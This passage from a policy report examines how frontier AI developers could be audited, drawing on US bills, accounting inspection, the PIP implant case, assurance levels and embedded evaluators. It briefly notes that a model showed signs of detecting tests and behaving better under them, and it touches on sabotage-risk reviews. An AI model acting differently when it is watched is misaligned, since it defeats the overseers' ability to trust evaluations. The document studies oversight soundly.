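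The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults, but it may also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of to protect their licences.

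The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Department of Commerce, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November.

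If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. That will probably help the idea of licensed verification more than the July text.

The July text would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. AB 1405 might survive even this version, because its duties fall on auditors.

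### Why a licence needs inspections

A licence deters bad work only if someone is likely to discover it. In the earlier example of renewals, an auditor could expect $9 million in future fees from one developer, and a harsh report cost it $4 million of that. If the auditor had five such clients, losing its licence would cost it $45 million.

If officials detect one false report in ten, a single lenient report carries an expected loss of $4.5 million, slightly more than the $4 million it saves. But an auditor that is lenient to all five clients saves $20 million. The chance that officials catch at least one of the five reports is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, so the expected loss is about $18 million and leniency pays. If officials detect one in five, the chance rises to 67 percent and the expected loss to $30 million, so honesty pays under the same licence.

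The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary could also see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request. These powers are useful, but the bill sets no schedule for using them.

### The accounting oversight board

The usual model for regular inspection is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Before then, large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean opinion in a review that became public in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

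The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five board members, exactly two of whom must be accountants by background. Listed companies and securities brokers pay for it through a levy, so it does not depend on fees negotiated with auditors. A firm must register with it to audit a listed company. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine, suspend or bar them, though the SEC must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

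Every year, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients. They visit other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. They choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They then read the working papers for selected parts of each audit, question the audit team, and decide whether the team had enough evidence for its opinion. The published report describes serious deficiencies without naming the client. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

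PCAOB staff reported that 39 percent of the audits they inspected in 2024 had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the Big Four in the United States, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. The figures show that qualified people at registered firms often fall short of their profession's standards, more than 20 years after inspections began. Inspectors pick many audits because they expect trouble, and an auditor can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence, so the figures do not measure how many companies published false accounts.

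Research suggests that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their countries refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, because nobody has a complete list of errors that auditors missed.

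Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of it through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. They used it to improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. Inspectors of AI auditors will also need cooling-off rules, since they will have few places to work other than the firms they inspect.

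The PCAOB's independence from politicians is limited too. The SEC replaced the PCAOB's whole board in 2017 and 2018, removed its chair in 2021, and got the next chair to resign in 2025. That year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law omitted it. The PCAOB then postponed a new standard on firms' quality controls by a year, and the SEC approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026. Supporters of these changes say the SEC could do the same job at lower cost. Whether or not they are right, an inspectorate that comes into conflict with a powerful industry needs funding and terms of office that its opponents cannot easily change.

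The table compares the PCAOB with the systems for AI auditors.

| System | Check before the auditor starts | Must developers use such an auditor? | Who can remove the auditor? | Regular inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | None by the state | Yes, from 2028 | Nobody | None |
| AB 1405 | Registration | No, but anyone doing covered audits must register from 2029 | Government Operations Agency, with a separate route for accountants | None; the agency responds to complaints |
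| SB 813 | Designation by the agency | No | Government Operations Agency | None specified; yearly reports from the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | None by the government | Yes, large developers | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (proposed) | Licence | Yes, very large developers | Under Secretary of Commerce | No schedule; extra assessments on demand |
| PCAOB | Registration | Yes, listed companies | PCAOB, subject to SEC review | Every year or every three years |

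The PCAOB relies on registration, as AB 1405 does, but most of its influence comes from inspecting firms' work after they register. Inspection could be more thorough for AI than for accounting because there are only six to twelve developers to audit. A small team could inspect every audit each year, so no firm would gain by learning in advance which audits would be inspected.

Inspectors would need records to review, but the limits that Illinois allows on note-taking could leave them with very few. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs and very large developers to keep supporting materials for at least five years. A state inspectorate would need the same rule, or a right to examine the files on the developer's premises.

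### Professional accreditation

A state could also use checks that professions already run. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States assess the organisations that issue certificates. They compare an organisation's procedures with international standards, read its files and watch its staff audit a client. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025, sets out what they should expect of organisations that certify AI management systems.

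This would be quicker than building a new agency, and AB 1405 already calls for auditors to list their accreditations. But a management-system certifier checks whether a company has sound procedures for handling AI. An accreditor can confirm that the certifier does this consistently, which is little evidence that the certifier could tell a strong weapons classifier from a weak one.

Individual qualifications have a similar limit. An exam can test whether someone knows how to sample records or keep evidence, but questions about attacks on AI models would go out of date quickly. Exams also depend on honest candidates. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of its staff shared answers to training tests over several years. Accreditation therefore suits the parts of a compliance audit that resemble other audits, but technical specialists need review by others in their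 field.

### What a licence missed at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to perhaps 300,000 women around the world. European law required an approved private organisation, called a notified body, to assess PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company officially approved for this work.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and staff hid the evidence before inspections. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

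TÜV Rheinland had the licence, experience and staff to audit PIP, but it had no reason to doubt what PIP showed it, and the rules of the time did not clearly require it to look further. Comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made would probably have exposed the fraud.

If a developer promises that classifiers screen every conversation except those of approved users, an auditor could compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifiers screened. If the model answered ten billion and the classifiers screened eight billion, the other two billion would all have to come from approved users. The auditor would have to get the logs from separate systems, preferably without giving the developer much notice.

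The European Union changed its rules after the scandal. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

### When an auditor has to pay

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in the German courts because TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that the implants might not comply. In France, after years of appeals, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to victims.

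American courts have traditionally been wary of such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable for mere negligence to everyone who relied on their work, because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". States have since adopted different rules, and investors can also sue auditors of listed companies under federal securities law. But Cardozo's worry applies with more force to an AI auditor, whose fee might be $2 million while a catastrophe could cost many billions.

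The FRONTIER Act would address this worry by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses from catastrophic risks in models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The owner of a destroyed power station would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied. An IVO that met its obligations under the bill and followed the regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Unlicensed compliance auditors would not get this protection.

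Under such a rule, TÜV Rheinland's victims would have lost in every court. Some protection is still justified, because small evaluators could not buy insurance against a catastrophe and might refuse the work. But near-total immunity removes one of the few penalties that do not depend on officials. A better compromise would be to make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fees, and require them to insure that amount. If the multiple were ten, an IVO paid $2 million would be liable for up to $20 million. That would compensate few victims of a catastrophe, but an insurer with $20 million at risk would want to know how carefully the IVO works.

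### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing worry, with some reason, that the industry will write the standards. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. A reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast says Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. People also move between the two sides. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one member of its writing group had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Organisations that favour verification also have influence. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, as the source of the bill.

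A good answer to the claim that licensing creates capture is that someone will set audit standards even without a licence. In Illinois, each developer and its chosen auditor will decide between themselves what a good audit is, with no public process. SB 813 at least requires the working groups to include safety experts and the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature. These requirements do not prevent capture, and a limit on industry seats, like the PCAOB's limit on accountants, would do more to prevent it.

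Licensing may also exclude small evaluators. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. Similarly, when Europe tightened its rules on medical devices, so few notified bodies had qualified by 2023 that legislators had to give manufacturers more time.

DeFond and Lennox also found that the accounting firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, so losing them was partly a benefit. AI is different because some of the smallest organisations have the most expertise. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting a licensed IVO subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for all of it. But subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules as the IVO, which might rule out the approach that Brundage and colleagues suggested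 for experts who still hold shares in a developer. Letting the Under Secretary approve narrow, published exceptions would be safer.

The last objection is that audit methods are too immature for a government to approve. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill licenses organisations instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

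That is a persuasive argument against a fixed test, but the bill has a similar problem. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Given the current state of evaluation science, it is hard to see how anyone could honestly make that finding. The regulations are due within 180 days of enactment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would write them.

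An honest Under Secretary might therefore license nobody. Very large developers would then never have to hire an IVO, because that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity for a client. A less scrupulous Under Secretary might approve plans that nobody has shown to work. Congress could avoid both outcomes by offering one-year provisional licences to applicants that are competent, free of conflicts of interest and open about what their methods cannot detect.

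## How deeply an audit examines a plan

TÜV Rheinland held the right licence and visited PIP eight times, but it never tested an implant. An auditor of a frontier developer could make the same mistake by basing its report only on the safety plan and conversations with the people who wrote it. How much confidence an audit deserves depends on what evidence the auditor examined and how much it accepted without checking.

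### What an auditor can look at

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as the published plan and an organisation chart, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, shows how it plans to do so. Operational information, gathered from interviews, shows whether staff follow the procedures. Technical information about the models comes from codebases and monitoring systems. The simplest review that Homewood and colleagues describe covers only structural information.

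Published documents can prove that a developer made a commitment and assigned someone to carry it out, but not that anyone carried it out. Internal records are better evidence, especially those staff made for their own use before anyone planned an audit. Even a signed release checklist doesn't prove that anyone ran the tests, so an auditor would also want the test results and dates.

Records can have gaps that an outsider cannot easily see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after the researchers had noticed gaps in the data. The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that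 they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Interviews can explain what records leave out, such as why a manager waived a test, but they are poor evidence of quantities. During METR's review of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

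That estimate also shows why access to unreleased models matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The results from internal models rule out that interpretation.

Auditors distinguish three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can examine everything inside it, including the weights. Grey-box access falls between the two. Testing with any of these can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because one successful test is enough. A test that finds no such ability proves much less, since a more skilful tester might have found it. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. LiFO's *«Νομίζω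 ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reported this of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed signs of noticing in about 13 percent of automated scenarios. An auditor should therefore present a clean result as a finding about the test and only as weaker evidence about ordinary use.

Computing logs can also help an auditor detect models that a developer may have trained without the auditor's knowledge. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If its logs account for only 8.1 million of them, the missing 900,000 would be enough to run 30,000 chips for a month. Somebody still has to find out whether the gap came from a secret training run or from something more ordinary, such as idle machines or bad bookkeeping.

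Even a correct finding can mislead if it covers only part of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test a developer's main product thoroughly but never see a version with weaker filters made for one large customer. Or the public product might be well defended while the servers that hold the model's weights are exposed, so a thief could steal the model and run it without filters.

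### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The table includes their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. The last column gives their view in January 2026 of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it could detect | Cost | Feasible |
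|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
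| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, any relevant record or employee, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly unknown way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

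The main difference between the lower and upper levels is whether the auditor can catch a company that lies. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a well-organised fraud. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which no party trusts another, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. Cost should not be an obstacle, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. The cost estimates for the upper levels look low for work that would involve several teams and physical inspections. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out any savings from automation.

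METR's review of Anthropic suggests that something like AAL-2 is already possible for a single question. Infobae reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models over 11 weeks. But METR was studying only how much AI had sped up research, and nobody has publicly completed an AAL-2 audit of a company's whole safety plan.

The Illinois Act does not specify an audit level. It requires the auditor to assess a developer's internal controls. An AAL-1 audit of one model would barely examine these, so the Act seems to require at least some of the records and interviews used in an AAL-2 audit. A developer could still hire a firm that reads the documents and accepts the developer's answers without checking them, and the attorney general would have to argue that the audit was inadequate.

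### One promise at each level

A developer promises to secure a model's weights to a stated standard before release. The standard requires the developer to approve everyone who can copy the weights, log every copy, and fix any serious weakness that a test attack reveals.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the security policy and a signed statement that the controls were in place, and asks the head of security a few questions. The auditor will notice if the policy omits the logging rule or if the test attack took place a month after release. Otherwise, it can conclude at most that the documents match the standard and that nothing it saw contradicts them.

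At AAL-2, the auditor samples the accounts that could reach the weights on the release date and checks whether each one was approved. It also reads the full report of the test attack and asks the engineers whether they fixed what it found. If 5 percent of the accounts lacked approval, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 8 percent of the time. But if just two accounts in 1,000 lacked approval, the same sample would miss both about 90 percent of the time, and a thief would need only one account to steal the weights. The auditor can therefore conclude that the controls generally worked where it looked, but not that no one had improper access or that no forgotten copy of the weights was in a partner's data centre.

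An AAL-3 auditor's software checks every account and every known copy throughout the year, so the auditor no longer has to rely on samples. The software also uses computing records to look for copies that the developer failed to list. The auditor could conclude that the developer met the standard on the day of release and has met it since, provided that nobody has tampered with the monitoring.

An AAL-4 auditor tries to rule out tampering. One team would examine logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and another would inspect the machines at short notice. Together, the teams could conclude that the company kept its promise even if they assumed it would try to cheat, but a flaw unknown to security experts could still make them wrong.

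All four are findings about whether the developer complied with a standard. An AAL-4 auditor could establish with great confidence that the developer had met the standard even if it was too low, for example because it would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service.

### Plans that promise little

Higher assurance makes it harder for developers to break a promise unnoticed, so it also gives them a reason to promise less. They can keep a commitment vague or remove it.

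Homewood and colleagues offer three ways to assess a plan, and the second and third help with vague commitments. A reviewer can use the plan as written, which lets the company decide what a promise to test models "regularly" means. The reviewer can instead translate the plan into controls, such as requiring a named team to test each new model before release and keep the results, and check each one. Or the reviewer can translate the plan into processes and judge how mature each one is, so an improvised testing routine scores lower than a settled one that the company reviews and improves. Both kinds of translation can be skewed by whoever does them. A developer may choose controls that it already meets, while an auditor who chooses them is partly writing the plan that it will assess. It is probably fairest for both to agree on the list before the audit starts and then publish it.

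Translating a commitment into terms an auditor can check does not help once the developer has dropped it. In its 2023 plan, Anthropic promised to pause if the necessary safeguards were not ready in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer hold itself to a pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would fall behind and lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that the science of evaluation had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It thought some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments,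 might be beyond any company acting alone. It offered more disclosure in place of the old commitment, through regular Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review.

The first of these reasons is serious, and Anthropic's chief executive made a related case in September when he called for the whole industry to slow down. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The change also gives an auditor less to enforce. If Anthropic found a dangerous ability in a model and its safeguards were not ready, an auditor under the 2023 plan could check the training logs to see whether the company had stopped training. Under the new plan, the auditor would check that Anthropic had written its Risk Report and obtained the right approvals, and Anthropic could pass while training continued.

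An earlier change was easier to miss. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth tier of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-tier protections without keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised its tiers in October 2024. It later said the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original commitment, however, had also covered tests for early warning signs. The main version history on Anthropic's website omitted the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

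An auditor who checked only the policy in force in May 2025 would have found no breach, and would have needed to compare it with earlier versions to catch such changes. Every audit report could list the commitments the developer had removed or weakened since the last audit, with the company's reasons. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their plans, so auditors could take most of this list from those publications. A legislature could go further and require each model to meet the plan in force when its training began, which would stop a developer from lowering a requirement just as a model was about to fail it.

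Developers sometimes have good reasons to drop a commitment, and an auditor who treated every deletion as a failure would encourage them to keep useless rules. If the auditor lists the changes instead, readers can judge whether each one was justified.

### The case against judging adequacy

An adequacy audit would catch a plan that promised too little. The main objection is that there is no agreement on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. If one auditor would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and another would not, they could honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a developer could then hire the more tolerant one.

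Other industries had the same problem, and regulators chose limits by judgment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public near an industrial hazard, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A legislature could choose a limit for AI too, and the FRONTIER Act would set a test of sorts by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. But a limit would be harder to apply to AI than to a chemical plant, where engineers can use records of past leaks to estimate how often leaks will happen. If expert estimates for an AI model range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a precise limit does not help much.

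An auditor can find fault with a developer's argument without deciding how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but showed that part of the company's reasoning did not hold. An auditor can also apply the developer's own standard. For example, Anthropic expects any developer at its biological weapons threshold to have a strong argument, and an auditor can examine whether Anthropic has one. Some failures would be unacceptable under any reasonable limit, such as a product whose classifiers nobody had switched on.

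An auditor cannot credibly certify that a developer's risk is acceptable until somebody with the authority to do so has defined acceptable risk. It can still report that the evidence does not support the company's claim, or that the claim depends on an untested assumption. It could also make its finding conditional, by reporting that the safeguards would be adequate if society accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year but not if it accepted only 1 in 100,000.

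### How often to audit

Illinois requires an audit every year, and Homewood and colleagues suggest the same interval for all but the simplest reviews. A yearly audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but not its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the filters, tools and instructions around a model as well as the model itself. A company that makes one significant change every three weeks makes about 17 a year, and an annual auditor would examine only one of the resulting versions.

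The problem of audit findings going out of date gets worse as development speeds up. If Anthropic now achieves in a year what used to take two, a finding about its models goes out of date in half the time.

A law could therefore also require a review after certain events, such as the release of a new model or a serious accident. METR's investigation at OpenAI was a review of this kind. But Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should prompt a new review, and a developer that may decide for itself will be tempted to understate a large change. A fixed list of events, such as any release under a new name or any incident that the developer must report to the state, would be cruder but safer, because the developer could not reinterpret it.

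To keep up with the fastest changes, auditors would need software that monitors the developer's systems continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. If one of these changed, the conclusion would lapse until someone had checked the new version. This would be more accurate than an annual certificate, but an overly sensitive system would create too much work. If each of those 17 changes took an auditor two days to examine, one product would require 34 working days a year. The auditor would have to ignore trivial changes, and would sometimes misjudge which ones were trivial.

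### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer can follow changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and let them publish their main findings without its editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge and to provide "employee-like" access. When Anthropic chose Accenture for the work, it said such evaluators could observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to the people involved.

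The companies took longer to agree on terms. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. They also discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work. Staff would be unlikely to speak freely to evaluators while a colleague was observing.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their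 findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restricted. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models where their task requires it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in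 advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that none of the four organisations can read employees' internal messages to one another.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not make the access "employee-like". ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, whom it will help fix problems during training. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge the result later.

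Neither company has invited an audit of its whole safety plan. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because with employee-level access they have as much to read as an employee and must also design their own tests. METR has a continuing presence at Anthropic, as in AAL-3, but lacks the authority to examine everything.

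### What bank examiners show about long stays

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work full-time inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks have hosted such examiners for decades, and the record gives some reason to worry.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found that the supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Examiners did not want to lose the goodwill they relied on to get information from a bank, and one employee told him of having seen "capture" set in within three weeks.

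Even examiners who work on site can miss important problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept important information from the regulator, and that examiners had overlooked warnings in the reports they did receive.

Losing examiners seems to make financial institutions riskier. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied American savings institutions after their regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and the office lost most of its staff. The institutions it supervised then had fewer examinations, took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The examiners had visited the institutions rather than being stationed there, so the study supports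 outside scrutiny in general more than a permanent on-site presence.

This evidence favours keeping evaluators inside developers but not leaving the final judgement to those evaluators alone. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve gave more say over the largest banks to a central committee that could compare one bank with another. An evaluation organisation could copy this by rotating its embedded staff and having colleagues who had never worked at the developer review the evidence. Reuters describes another proposal from developers, to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make comparison harder, but the organisation could still compare two companies by using separate teams, as long as the terms allowed the teams to share their conclusions.

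The law entitles bank examiners to enter a bank and see its records, and the bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. After six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Six days is too short for the evaluators to have grown attached to the staff, so the pressure came from the terms of access, and rotating the evaluators would not remove it.

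## What an audit report discloses and what follows from a bad one

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer ran one of its products for 19 days without weapons classifiers, although the developer had promised in its safety plan to use them on every product. The developer's engineers need to know which setting failed, and its board needs to know why no alarm went off. The public should learn that the company broke a promise about weapons, but a full description of the failure could help someone cause it again. The audit's value therefore depends on who reads which parts of the report and on what anyone has to do about the findings.

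### What goes into the report

Brundage and colleagues propose that the audit report begin with the scope of the audit, including anything left out and why, such as insufficient money or refused access. The report would then give the level of assurance, the overall conclusion with any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations. The reasoning should be full enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record the developer's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final version.

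An audit report can easily hide a refusal of access. If a developer has 12 products and withholds the logs for two, the statement "we found no product without classifiers" could be true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat a refusal without good reason as evidence against the developer (an "adverse inference"). The accounting standards they cite only require auditors who cannot get enough evidence to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. This milder rule seems fairer here, because missing logs do not prove that the classifiers were off.

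The Illinois Act does not require the report to state a level of assurance or to list what the developer withheld. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent nine months testing systems could both report that the developer had "substantially complied". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires auditors of large online platforms to explain what they could not audit and why.

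### Who receives which version

The table compares the versions that Brundage and colleagues propose with what the Illinois Act requires.

| Reader | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Board and senior executives | Full report | No rule |
| Government | Full report for regulators in some cases; a lightly redacted one for other relevant bodies | Redacted report |
| Other staff | Possibly a lightly redacted report | No rule |
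| Public | Summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair | Summary and redacted report |

Illinois gives the public more than Brundage and colleagues ask for, and may give regulators less.

A company that voluntarily reviews itself could choose to publish nothing. Homewood and colleagues say secrecy can make managers and employees more open with reviewers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators already keeps its reviews of power plants confidential, though a plant may disclose that a review took place. But outsiders get no assurance from a secret review, and very little from being told only that one happened.

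Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the audit summary, as often happens in finance, to reduce the risk that the company leaves out bad news. In Illinois the developer publishes a "high-level summary", and the Act does not require the auditor to write or approve it. The ban on false statements provides some protection, because a developer would risk a penalty if it announced a year of full compliance when its auditor had reported 19 days without classifiers.

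### Publication and penalties in Illinois

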